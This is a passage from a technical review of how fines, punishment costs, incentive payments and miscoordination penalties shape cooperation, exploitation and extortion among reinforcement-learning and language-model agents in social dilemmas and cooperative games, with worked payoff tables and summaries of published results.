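A group can earn more when punishment has a small cost than when it is free. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* compared free punishment with punishment that cost 1 or 2 cents. In its first experiment, both groups that paid 1 cent to punish earned more than the group that punished for free. That group punished excessively, and its penalties for defection were severe enough to reduce the whole group's earnings. The equilibrium conditions leave out this possible benefit of a cost.

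### Sanctions among language-model agents

A language model with fixed weights receives the fine f and the punishment cost c as text in its prompt. Any later change in its behavior comes from the history of play in that prompt, since the model does not update a value estimate when another agent fines it. A sweep over f and c would therefore test how the model responds to a description of the game, not whether the penalty changes what it learns from rewards.

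In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models play the type of public goods game that Nikiforakis and Normann used, with four players, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4 per token. A punishment stage raised contributions by about 12 tokens in the human comparison data, but lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens among the models. Teo changed the sanction's name in the prompt but not its payoffs, so the experiment can't show whether a larger fine or cheaper punishment would have reversed the effect.

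Other results in the same study suggest that the models did not adapt much to how the game was going. Without punishment, human contributions declined over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models also did not contribute less in the final round when the prompt had announced it. However, Qwen 2.5 is now an old model family, and the largest model in Teo's study has 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may react differently.

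*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let language models choose in each round whether to join an institution whose members could reward or punish one another at a cost. Unlike people, the models preferred rewarding contributors to punishing free-riders. A larger fine would have little effect among agents that seldom impose it.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied agents harvesting a shared resource that they can deplete. Agents can pay to fine someone who harvests too much, and any agent whose wealth falls below zero drops out. Gupta and colleagues varied the size of the fine in test runs with ten agents that followed simple programmed rules. In their comparison of language models, they instead varied how rich the environment was and how selfish the agents were at the start. The models did not see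 the payoff formula and had to infer the consequences of punishing from what happened.

The closest study to a penalty sweep is *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which varied the risk of a loss that the whole group suffers if its members contribute too little. As the title indicates, the agents' cooperation did not adapt to the situation. A collective loss differs from a fine because it also hits those who contributed, and no agent gives up any of its own payoff to impose it. No published study appears to have varied both the fine and the punishment cost among language-model agents, so Tang and colleagues' grid has no known counterpart for these agents.

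## How penalties can produce exploitation

A fine in the Chicken range makes one-sided exploitation an equilibrium, but exploitation can arise with other fines. It also occurs when agents fine cooperators, when they earn rewards for punishing, and when one agent steers what the other learns. The cooperation rate is often high in these cases, so experimenters need other measurements to detect the exploitation.

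### Fines on cooperators

Under Schmid and colleagues' rule, an agent can collect a fine from a cooperator as easily as from a defector, and some of their agents learned to fine cooperators, which is called antisocial punishment. In the game with 64 agents and a fine of 160, averaged over 25 runs, about 50 agents ended up cooperating and penalising defection, about 10 cooperated but penalised cooperation, and about 4 defected and penalised cooperation.

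The game matches agents at random, so the counts are enough to estimate what each group gains and loses through fines per round (rounded):

| Behaviour | Agents | Fines collected | Fines paid | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, penalises defection | 50 | 10 | 36 | −25 |
| Cooperates, penalises cooperation | 10 | 150 | 33 | +117 |
| Defects, penalises cooperation | 4 | 152 | 127 | +25 |

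Every fine one agent pays is income for another, so the balances add up to zero across the population. Total reward therefore doesn't show that 50 agents are losing to the other 14. The majority keeps cooperating because an agent that switched to defecting would pay about 124 per round in fines instead of 36.

By the same estimate, about 80% of the fines fall on cooperators, partly because hardly any defectors are left to fine. A clearer measure is how often each action leads to a fine, which is 22% for cooperation and 79% for defection.

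For games with graded contributions, Teo used a "targeting slope", which relates the punishment an agent receives to how much it contributed. A positive slope means higher contributors receive more punishment. Some of Teo's language models had a positive slope, but its direction changed with model size, and its value varied considerably with prompt wording. People sometimes punish contributors in retaliation, but the models showed almost no link between the punishment they received in one round and the punishment they gave in the next. Where the tendency to punish higher contributors was strongest, it was already present in round 1.

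### More cooperation, less reward

Antisocial punishment can also lower a whole group's reward while cooperation rises. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, trained populations of five deep Q-network agents. In each episode, pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and punishment was possible after each round. Punishment was either direct, where the two players could punish each other, or third-party, where agents outside the pair could punish them.

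Punishing took 10 from the punisher and 3 from the target. An agent that punished a defector also received a bonus of 7 in one version and 12 in the other.

| Action | Effect on punisher | Effect on target | Effect on total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing a defector, bonus of 7 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Punishing a defector, bonus of 12 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Punishing a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −13 |

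Dasgupta and Musolesi repeated each experiment 20 times. With the bonus of 7, no population learned to punish and all ended in defection. Agents in some populations could choose partners by reputation. Punishing a defector improved an agent's reputation, but this did not make up for the net loss of 3. With the bonus of 12, every population learned to cooperate.

Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and allowing both led to the most. But direct punishment gave the highest total reward, and allowing both gave the lowest. A possible reason, based on the table, is that with the bonus of 12, punishing one cooperator reduces total reward as much as punishing 13 defectors.

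Agents with direct punishment punished many cooperators at first. Defection remained common for about 350 episodes, which gave them plenty of practice at punishing defectors, and eventually they punished almost no one else. Agents with third-party punishment cooperated sooner but never stopped punishing some cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defection became rare before these agents had learned whom they benefited from punishing.

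The difference may not be due only to who punishes. Agents in the third-party populations could also see reputations when deciding whether to cooperate, while agents in the direct-punishment populations saw only the previous moves.

Dasgupta and Musolesi varied only one payoff constant, the bonus, and tried two values, one on each side of the break-even point of 10. They also varied the population size from 5 to 30, with little effect. They kept the punishment cost at 10 and the fine at 3, so the results don't show how cooperation depends on either. The ratio of fine to cost was 0.3, well below 1, the lowest ratio in Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment with students.

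Total reward in this experiment includes the bonus, which is not deducted from any agent's reward. Without the bonus, every punishment lowers the group's total reward by 13, regardless of the target. A study has to list game payoffs, punishment costs, fines and bonuses separately to show whether cooperation has made the group better off. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) warns that higher contributions do not necessarily improve welfare among people either.

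### Punishing for its own sake

Agents that earn a reward for punishing may stop pursuing anything else. Tang and colleagues tested CNM, a method in which agents enforce norms that depend on a group consensus and receive an artificial reward for punishing. In the Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing every action. They never learned to collect coins, so they earned almost nothing from the game itself.

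Agents probably found it easier to learn to earn reward by punishing than by collecting coins, because they have to walk to a coin but can punish from wherever they are. With only two agents, they can also easily reach a consensus that every action deserves punishment.

Dasgupta and Musolesi's bonus is safer because an agent receives it only for punishing a defector, so agents stop earning it once nobody defects. But if the bonus is too large, agents can earn more by defecting and punishing each other than by cooperating. Suppose the cost in the running example is still 10 and the fine is still 3, but the bonus is 17. Two cooperators earn 3 each, while two agents that defect and punish each other earn 1 − 3 − 10 + 17 = 5 each.

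In a single round, either agent would do better to cooperate, since it would avoid the fine and could still punish its partner, for a total of 0 − 10 + 17 = 7. But if one act of cooperation permanently ends the arrangement, agents that are patient enough (γ ≥ 0.5) gain by continuing to defect. The same threshold applies to sustaining cooperation in the running example without a fine.

Tang and colleagues could see the collapse because they plotted only the rewards from the environment. If they had included the rewards for punishing, the same runs might have looked successful.

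### Payments that stop

Agents can also influence each other by rewarding cooperation. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) studied an algorithm called Learning to Incentivize Others. Each agent learns how much of its own reward to give the other, taking into account how the transfer will change the other's behaviour. Once the other agent has learned the desired behaviour, the agent giving the reward can gain by stopping the transfers.

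Chelărescu tested this in Escape Room, a game in which one agent has to pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door. Any move, including pulling the lever, costs 1 unless it takes the agent out through an open door. Chelărescu lowered the reward for leaving from the usual 10 to 1.1. Without payments, both agents learned to stay where they were and earned 0. With payments, one agent learned to pull the lever and kept doing so after the other had stopped paying, so the agent at the door kept the whole reward.

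Total reward rose slightly, from 0 to about 0.1, but the agent at the lever was worse off than if it had never accepted a payment. Chelărescu measures this exploitation as the reward an agent would earn by learning without payments minus the reward it earns with them, including the payments it receives, or zero if the difference is negative.

The result depends heavily on what happens without payments. When the door reward is 10, independent learners both rush to the door and lose 1 each. An unpaid agent at the lever also loses 1, so the metric does not count it as exploited:

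| Door reward | Reward without payments | Unpaid agent at the lever | Agent at the door | Exploitation metric | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | −1 | 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |

As a remedy, Chelărescu gave agents an action that rejects incoming payments. This ended the exploitation but also the cooperation, and both agents went back to earning 0. A door reward of 1.1 leaves little room for a fair deal, because the agent at the lever needs at least 1 to break even and the agent at the door loses out if it pays more than 1.1. Chelărescu did not test the remedy with a larger door reward, which might make a fair payment easier to find.

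The agent that pays can also end up worse off. In Cleanup, one agent has to clean a river so that apples grow for the other to collect. Without payments, independent learners earned about 5 each. With payments, the cleaner earned about 100 and the collector, which paid it, ended with about −60. Whenever the collector tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cooperating. Payments quadrupled the total reward but left the collector about 65 points worse off.

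Total reward would not have revealed the exploitation in either game. Chelărescu's metric identifies agents that would do better without payments. The payoff gap also shows unequal divisions that the metric misses because the disadvantaged agent would do just as badly without payments.

### Unequal outcomes between identical learners

One agent can exploit another even when both have the same ability and face the same rules. Fujimoto and Kaneko showed that their identical learners can settle into stable exploitation only if T − R is greater than P − S, meaning that an agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. The exploiter then has the stronger incentive to defect, because its partner cooperates more often. The running example meets this condition, since T − R is 2 and P − S is 1. When Fujimoto and Kaneko raised R to 4.5, the learners reached only mutual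 cooperation or mutual defection.

A fine on every defection lowers T and P equally, so it leaves the condition unchanged. A fine f only for exploiting a cooperator lowers T alone, and in the running example a fine of 1 rules out stable exploitation. If only cooperators punish, the punishment cost c also lowers S, so f + c has to reach 1. The learners may still end up in mutual defection.

Small differences at the start can decide who exploits whom. In one set of simulations with R = 3.25, both learners began with a 90% chance of cooperating after the other cooperated. Learner 1 had a 10% chance of forgiving a defection. Fujimoto and Kaneko varied only learner 2's chance of forgiving:

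| Learner 2's initial chance of forgiving | Lasting outcome |
|---|---|
| 10% | Mutual cooperation |
| 25% | Learner 1 exploits learner 2 |
| 65% | Mutual cooperation |
| 70% | Learner 2 exploits learner 1 |

At 25%, both learners become more cooperative at first. Learner 2 then forgives so readily that learner 1 gains by defecting more, and learner 2 responds by cooperating even when learner 1 defects. At 65%, learner 1's exploitation is too severe to last, so learner 2 starts to punish defection and cooperation returns. At 70%, learner 2 punishes so strongly that learner 1 ends up more cooperative than learner 2.

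Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, observed a similar split when they trained pairs of identical language models to play Chicken. In each of ten runs, the pair settled into one of the two equilibria in which one agent yields and the other doesn't. Averaging each agent's rewards over such runs can hide this inequality, but the absolute payoff gap in each run shows it.

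### Extortion

An agent can also force an unequal division with a fixed strategy. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how, using the payoffs of the running example. Call the amount by which an agent's payoff exceeds that of mutual defection (here 1) its surplus. An extortion strategy ensures that the extorter's average surplus is a fixed multiple of its opponent's. For a multiple of 3, one such strategy is:

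| Who cooperated last round | Extorter's chance of cooperating next | Change from its last move | Extorter's surplus minus 3 × opponent's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 |
| Only the extorter | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 |
| Only the opponent | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game, the extorter switches from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, so these changes average zero. Each entry in the last column is 26 times the one beside it, so that column also averages zero. The extorter's average surplus is therefore three times its opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

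The opponent does best by always cooperating. The extorter then cooperates in 7 of 11 rounds and averages 3.73, while the opponent averages 1.91. The cooperation rate is 82% and total reward is 5.64 out of a possible 6, which looks like successful cooperation, and the exploitation is visible only in the payoff gap of 1.82.

An externally imposed fine can make extortion worse. With a fine of 0.5 on every defection, mutual defection pays 0.5 instead of 1. An extorter that still takes three times its opponent's surplus over that payoff now averages 3.71, almost the same as before, but the opponent's average falls to 1.57. The opponent never pays the fine because it never defects, but it still loses because the fine makes refusing to cooperate a worse alternative.

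Learning agents can discover extortion. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that agents trained to take their partners' learning into account found strategies similar to Press and Dyson's. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a language model to influence a partner that was also learning. They updated the model only once for every five updates of its partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model averaged 3.96 per round and its partner 0.1, while two ordinary learners averaged 1 each. Press and Dyson's strategies never leave an opponent with less than it would get from mutual defection. This partner had learned to cooperate, even though it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting.

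Extortion can also be a step towards cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent against many fixed strategies, so that it learned to adapt to its opponent within a game. A second agent, trained only against the first, learned to extort it. Two extorters both became more cooperative when trained against each other.

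The payoff gap between two copies of an agent can therefore be small even if the agent would exploit a different partner. A better test is to fix the trained agent's strategy and pair it with a range of opponents. If its surplus is always about the same multiple of theirs, and that multiple is greater than 1, the agent is extorting them. Learned strategies are unlikely to fit this pattern perfectly because the formal definition of extortion requires a precise algebraic relationship between the probabilities of cooperating, as *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes.

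## Penalties for failed coordination

When all agents share one reward, none can gain by exploiting another, but a penalty can still stop them from cooperating. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, showed this with the penalty game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions, here called left, safe and right:

| | The other plays left | The other plays safe | The other plays right |
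|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays left | 10 | 0 | k |
| Agent plays safe | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent plays right | k | 0 | 10 |

Each cell holds the reward that both agents receive. The miscoordination penalty k applies when one agent goes left and the other goes right. Choosing the same action, whether left, right or safe, is an equilibrium for every k, since an agent that switches alone gets 0 or k. The best outcome therefore remains an equilibrium as the penalty grows, but it becomes harder to learn.

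Early in training, the partner chooses roughly at random. Going left then earns an average of (10 + 0 + k)/3, and playing safe earns (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2/3. When k is below −8, safe has the higher average, so both agents learn to prefer it. They then keep playing safe, because going left against a partner that plays safe earns 0 instead of 2.

This problem is called *relative overgeneralization*. An agent judges each action by its average reward over everything its partner might do, so an action that is tolerable whatever the partner does can rank above one that is excellent only if the partner chooses the right action. The average is accurate for a partner that moves at random, but it is a poor estimate of what two trained agents could achieve. If the partner never went right, k would not matter, and going left would be better whenever the partner went left more than one time in six.

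The penalty k falls on failed attempts at the action the designer wants to encourage, and early in training most attempts fail. A fine for defection instead lowers the reward for the action the designer wants to discourage, so raising it usually helps, with exceptions such as the Chicken range and costly peer punishment.

### The early results and a later benchmark

Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty k from −100 to 0 and averaged 100 runs. The larger the penalty, the less often the agents reached one of the equilibria worth 10. At −100, they were almost certain to settle on safe actions.

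The agents in this sweep learned a value for each pair of actions and counted how often the partner had chosen each action. They weighted each pair's value by how often the partner had chosen its action in that pair, so they could learn that matching on left gave a reward of 10 and still play safe. The resulting averages are nearly the same as an independent Q-learner's. Garrido-Merchán warns that reaching a Nash equilibrium is little indication of performance, and here an equilibrium could give a reward of 10 or 2.

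Claus and Boutilier's climbing game adds a path that leads away from the best outcome:

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| First agent plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Against a random partner, C has the highest average reward for both agents, so they start there and receive 5. The second agent then discovers that switching to B raises the reward to 6, and the first also switches to B, which raises it to 7. They stay there because reaching 11 would require both to switch to A at once, and an agent that switches alone incurs a penalty of 30 for both. Researchers still use both games as tests, for example in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025).

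*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) tested nine deep learning algorithms on the penalty game, with five seeds each. Each episode lasted 25 rounds, so the best possible total was 250 and playing safe throughout earned 50.

| k | Agents share one network | Agents have separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All nine about 250 | All nine about 250 |
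| −25 | All nine about 50 | Five averaged 50, three 90 and one 130 |
| −50, −75 and −100 | All nine about 50 | All nine averaged about 50 |

The exceptions at a penalty of −25 were all policy-gradient methods. An average of 90 is consistent with one run scoring 250 and four scoring 50, and an average of 130 is consistent with two runs scoring 250 and three scoring 50.

An average of 50 does not necessarily mean that every run played safe. VDN and QMIX, two of the algorithms with separate networks, had a confidence interval of 50 ± 100 at every penalty, which is consistent with one run at 250 and four at 0. Papoudakis and colleagues report results from the point in training with the highest average, so these runs may have changed later.

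Penalties beyond −25 lowered scores during training without changing the results most algorithms eventually reached. With shared networks, the independent Q-learners' average over all of training fell from 45 at −25 to 30 at −100, while their best result stayed at 50. The random-partner threshold of −8 lies between the first two penalties in the benchmark, so the results cannot show the penalty at which each algorithm began to fail.

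### Penalising lone hunters

Most later experiments use predator-prey tasks, in which several agents must try to capture a prey at the same time. If too few try, the whole team loses k. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) gives the example of two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal. Each has good reason not to attack while the other behaves unpredictably.

Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *UneVEn*, derived when this happens with two hunters. Let r be the reward for a joint capture and π the probability that the partner attempts one. Attempting a capture then earns πr + (1 − π)k on average. Holding back earns πk, because the partner's lone attempt costs both of them. Leaving aside future rewards, holding back is better when

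r < |k| × (1/π − 2).

If the partner attempts a capture one time in three, holding back is better only when the penalty is larger than the reward. If the partner attempts one only one time in ten, the penalty only has to exceed an eighth of the reward. The problem therefore gets worse over time, because as hunters attempt fewer captures, smaller penalties are enough to deter their partners. If the partner attempts a capture at least half the time, no penalty makes holding back better. Risk dominance would therefore miss the problem, because it assumes the partner attempts a capture exactly half the time.

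Many of the algorithms tested on these tasks use *value factorization*. During training, they estimate the value of the team's joint action by combining a separate estimate for each agent. After training, each agent can act using only its own estimate. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the individual estimates. QMIX combines them with a neural network in which raising one agent's estimate never lowers the team's.

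Both methods make an agent rank its actions the same way whatever its teammates do, but a hunter should attempt a capture only if another hunter does. To overcome this limit, QTRAN and weighted QMIX (WQMIX) add a second, unrestricted estimate of the team's value, while QPLEX and ResQ add correction terms.

Gupta and colleagues used eight predators, required three for a capture, and set the capture reward at 1. Two later studies, both from 2025, required two predators and set the reward at 10. One is *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. The other is *Heterogeneous Value Decomposition Policy Fusion for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, called *Policy Fusion* in the table.

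| Study | k | VDN | QMIX | WQMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | −0.004 | Learned | Failed | Learned | Failed |
| Gupta and colleagues | −0.008, −0.012, −0.016 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Zhang and colleagues | −2 | Learned | Failed | Learned slowly | Learned slowly |
| Zhang and colleagues | −4 | Failed | Failed | Learned slowly | Learned slowly |
| *Policy Fusion* | −2 | Failed | Failed | Poor, varied widely | Not reported |

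When the agents failed, they usually stopped attempting captures and earned about zero. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same when they tested penalties of 0, −2 and −5 in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Every method did well without a penalty, but WQMIX could handle only moderate penalties and ResQ's results fluctuated.

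The penalties in Gupta and colleagues' task are small compared with a reward of 1, but they can add up early on. Three predators have to act together, so failed attempts can vastly outnumber successful ones at first.

The two 2025 studies report different results for VDN at a penalty of −2. By the two-hunter formula, with a reward of 10, agents learn to hold back if their partner attempts a capture less than 14% of the time at −2, or less than 22% of the time at −4. A modest difference in early exploration could therefore determine the result at −2. Zhang and colleagues reduced exploration more slowly than usual, which may have helped VDN.

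The problem can also go unnoticed when a benchmark omits the penalty. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used set of combat tasks, by default does not penalise a team for losing its own units. When Gupta and colleagues weighted those losses as heavily as the enemy's, VDN, QMIX and several newer methods failed on many maps. At half that weight, VDN and QMIX still solved nearly all of them.

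### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is optimism, which means judging an action by the best reward it has produced instead of the average. In the penalty game, left and right then both score 10 and safe scores 2, but the agents have no basis for choosing between left and right. In Claus and Boutilier's experiment at k = −10, purely optimistic agents did badly. When the agents also weighted each action's best reward by the probability that the partner would play the matching action, they reached an equilibrium worth 10 every time. Agents that used an equal mix of the best reward and the ordinary average also reached one every time, with smaller losses during learning.

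Lenient learning is a form of optimism in which agents ignore many low rewards early in training, when their partners are still acting at random, and fewer later on. Lenient agents can mistake a lucky reward for a sign of a good action. If one action gives a reward of 0 or 12 with equal probability and another always gives 10, an optimistic agent prefers the first, although it averages only 6. The designer also has to choose how quickly leniency fades, which adds a hyperparameter.

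Zhang and colleagues use optimism only for exploration. Each agent has a second network that estimates the highest return each action could lead to, and its exploratory moves favour actions with high estimates. Its other moves follow the ordinary estimates. This makes joint captures more common in the training data, and versions of VDN and QMIX with this change learned at penalties of both −2 and −4, faster than the other methods. The change requires extra networks and another setting to choose. In theory the optimistic network should ignore every result below its current estimate, but Zhang and colleagues gave such results a small weight because the training targets are themselves estimates.

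Agents can also coordinate their exploration by practising easier tasks. Gupta and colleagues' method, UneVEn, trains agents on many variations of the reward at once, including some with smaller penalties. The agents solve the easy variations first, then use what they learned to explore the harder ones. The best version of UneVEn solved the task at every penalty in the table. After training at −0.004, its agents also succeeded at −0.2 and −0.5 without further training. Agents trained with VDN and WQMIX did not, because they had never learned to avoid failed attempts. UneVEn requires knowing which events make up the reward and how much each counts, and the amount to learn grows with the number of events.

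*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar et al., 2020) instead changes how much each error counts during training. In its example, two agents each choose among three actions. Both receive 8 if they both choose the risky action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX gives equal weight to errors on all nine combinations, so the many bad ones lower its estimate of the best. Weighted QMIX gives less weight to errors on combinations that appear inferior.

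Rashid and colleagues present this example as a limit on what QMIX can represent, but training also seems to be partly responsible. If both agents rank the risky action last, the best fit values a match on it at (8 − 4 × 12)/5 = −8, close to the −7.76 that Zhang and colleagues got from their trained QMIX. If both rank it first, QMIX can value a match correctly at 8 and everything else at −6. This lowers the total squared error from 320 to 288, so QMIX could represent a better solution than the one it reached in training.

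Tao and colleagues explain such failures with *stable points*, joint actions that remain the preferred choice once training has settled on them. An algorithm can have several stable points, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts. Rashid and colleagues proved that WQMIX can always recover the best joint action with some weight if the values are known exactly. Tao and colleagues dispute this with a payoff table for which they find that no weight works.

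The paper's own method chooses actions in several rounds. In one example, matching on three different actions gives a payoff of 8, 3 or 5, and mismatches give −12 or 0. If the first round selects the match worth 5, the method subtracts 5 from every payoff and replaces negative results with 0. The match worth 8 now has a value of 3 and every other outcome, including the penalties, is 0, so the second round selects that match. This method performed best in predator-prey even with a penalty of −5. However, each agent needs access to the whole team's provisional choice from the previous round. With five agents and eight actions each, good combinations were so rare that even this method often missed the best one.

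Other methods let agents take one another's actions into account directly. Böhmer and colleagues' coordination graphs learn values for pairs of agents, and the agents exchange messages before acting. This method solved predator-prey tasks that the other algorithms they tested could not, but it requires communication. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) builds dependencies between agents' actions into the policy. In its experiments, adding a penalty for failed coordination sharply reduced the success of all the comparison methods, while the new method remained robust. Standard algorithms thus still fail because of relative overgeneralization in 2026, and the methods that overcome it need additional networks, knowledge of the reward or information about teammates.

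### Penalties that help coordination

Some designers add a penalty during training to teach agents to avoid conflicts with each other. *Coordination Matters* (2026) describes a task in which five agents divide up twelve jobs and sometimes choose the same one. A training penalty of 1 for each agent that lost such a conflict reduced conflicts by 4% to 22%, depending on the algorithm. The return from the task, excluding the penalty, changed by less than 0.4%. An agent can avoid this penalty by choosing another job, whereas a hunter can avoid the risk of a lone attempt only by giving up on the capture.

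*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) varied the size of a training penalty in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and tested how well agents worked with partners they had not trained with. Agents trained without the penalty did worst in all three additional kitchen layouts. Performance improved as the penalty increased, then declined when the penalty became large enough to discourage useful behaviour.

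## Penalty size relative to the other rewards

The claim that "a penalty of 1 produces cooperation" can't be interpreted without knowing the other payoffs. In the running example, an agent gains T − R = 2 by exploiting a cooperator, so a penalty of 1 removes only half the gain. With payoffs of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the gain is 0.2, and the same penalty is five times the gain. With payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0, the gain is 20, so the penalty removes only a twentieth of it and barely reduces the incentive to exploit.

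### Games that differ only in units

Suppose a designer multiplies every payoff, including any fines, by a positive number a and then adds a constant b. A strategy that was worth V in the infinitely repeated game is now worth aV + b/(1 − γ). The second term is the same for every strategy, so the ranking of strategies doesn't change, and neither do the best responses and equilibria. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 3 from every reward lowers each total by 30. Endless mutual cooperation falls from 30 to 0, and defecting against grim trigger falls from 14 to −16, so cooperating is still worth 16 more. (This fails if agents can end the game themselves, because losing 3 a round is a reason to end it early.)

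Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proved that among transformations that convert each payoff separately, only positive scaling and shifting preserve the equilibria of every one-round game. The multiplier can differ between players, and the added constant can depend on what the opponents do.

Subtracting a constant that depends on the opponent's action can prevent cooperation in a repeated game. If an agent in the running example loses 2 whenever the other cooperates, the payoffs become T = 3, R = 1, P = 1 and S = 0. Defecting is still the best response in one round, by the same margins as before. But mutual cooperation now gives the same reward as mutual defection, so the threat of permanent defection can't sustain cooperation at any γ.

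### A shift that changes what agents learn

Learning algorithms contain numbers in the same units as the rewards, the simplest being initial Q-values, and these don't adjust when the rewards change. Suppose two identical Q-learners in the running example have α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, no exploration and every Q-value at zero. Both have just defected, and both break ties by defecting, so they defect again. Each receives 1, which raises its Q-value for defecting after mutual defection to 0.1. The Q-value for cooperating after mutual defection is still 0, so both agents defect forever.

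Subtracting 3 from every reward gives T = 2, R = 0, P = −2 and S = −3. The same agents now behave as follows:

| Round | Previous round | Both agents | Reward | Entry after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mutual defection | Defect | −2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | Mutual defection | Cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Mutual cooperation | Defect | −2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | Mutual defection | Cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| 5 onwards | Mutual cooperation | Cooperate | 0 | 0 |

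The agents' estimates start at 0, and defecting turns out worse than that in both states, so they switch to cooperating. If every estimate had started at −30 instead, the agents would have defected forever, as in the original game.

Cooperation is fragile here because if one agent later defected at random, the reward of 2 would raise its entry for defecting from −0.2 to 0.02, just above its entry for cooperating.

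*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which cooperation lasts. It studies two copies of an agent that share one Q-table and start out defecting. The agents leave mutual defection only if the initial value of cooperating in that state exceeds P/(1 − γ). This threshold is 10 in the running example and −20 after the shift, so an initial value of zero meets the condition only after the shift.

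Under further conditions on the initial values, the learning rate and exploration, they prove that the agents go on to learn win-stay, lose-shift. The proof assumes that this strategy is an equilibrium, so it doesn't apply to the running example without a fine. In deep Q-learning, random network weights determine the initial values, so the designer has less control over how optimistic the agents are.

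### Settings that depend on scale

A softmax rule chooses cooperation with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/τ)), where d is the estimated value of cooperating minus that of defecting and τ is the temperature. With d = 1 and τ = 1, the agent cooperates 73% of the time. Multiplying all payoffs by 10 raises this to 99.995%, so the agent almost stops exploring. Adding a constant to every reward leaves d unchanged once the estimates have adjusted.

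The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on the scale of the payoffs. In Geng and colleagues' equation, multiplying the payoffs by 10 while keeping η at 1.5 gives the same stable outcomes as the original payoffs with η = 0.15. The low-cooperation outcome, which η = 1.5 removed under the original payoffs, becomes stable again.

In a basic policy-gradient method, multiplying the rewards by 10 makes each update ten times as large, just as a higher learning rate would. Sun, Pieroth and colleagues derive a condition that shows this in *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives*. Their agents learn to pay each other for cooperating, and both start from the same position. Lasting cooperation is guaranteed if α(R − S)/(1 − γ) is at least 1, where α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and S is the payoff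 for cooperating with a defector. Otherwise, the probability of cooperating doesn't converge to 1. With payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 and γ = 0.99, the learning rate has to be at least 0.005. Dividing the payoffs by 10 raises that minimum to 0.05.

Many algorithms also clip gradients, shortening any that exceed a set length to that length. With a limit of 1, the algorithm leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. If rewards increase tenfold, the gradient's length becomes 5 and the algorithm cuts it to 1, so the update only doubles. Once gradients reach the limit, a larger fine can change an update's direction but not its size.

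Payoff scale also affects language models that play from a prompt, although they have none of these settings. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which five commercial models played 10,000 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of themselves. The researchers multiplied the penalties in the prompt by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed substantially with the factor, often in opposite directions for different models, so an average over models could hide the effect. When no number in the payoff table exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative".

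### How large a fixed token has to be

In mutual acknowledgment token exchange (MATE), agents reward each other with tokens of a fixed value x. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends a token to its neighbours. Each neighbour answers with x if it is also satisfied after receiving the token, and with −x if it isn't. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, summarise the effect on a Prisoner's Dilemma:

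| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R + 2x | S + x |
| Agent defects | T − x | P |

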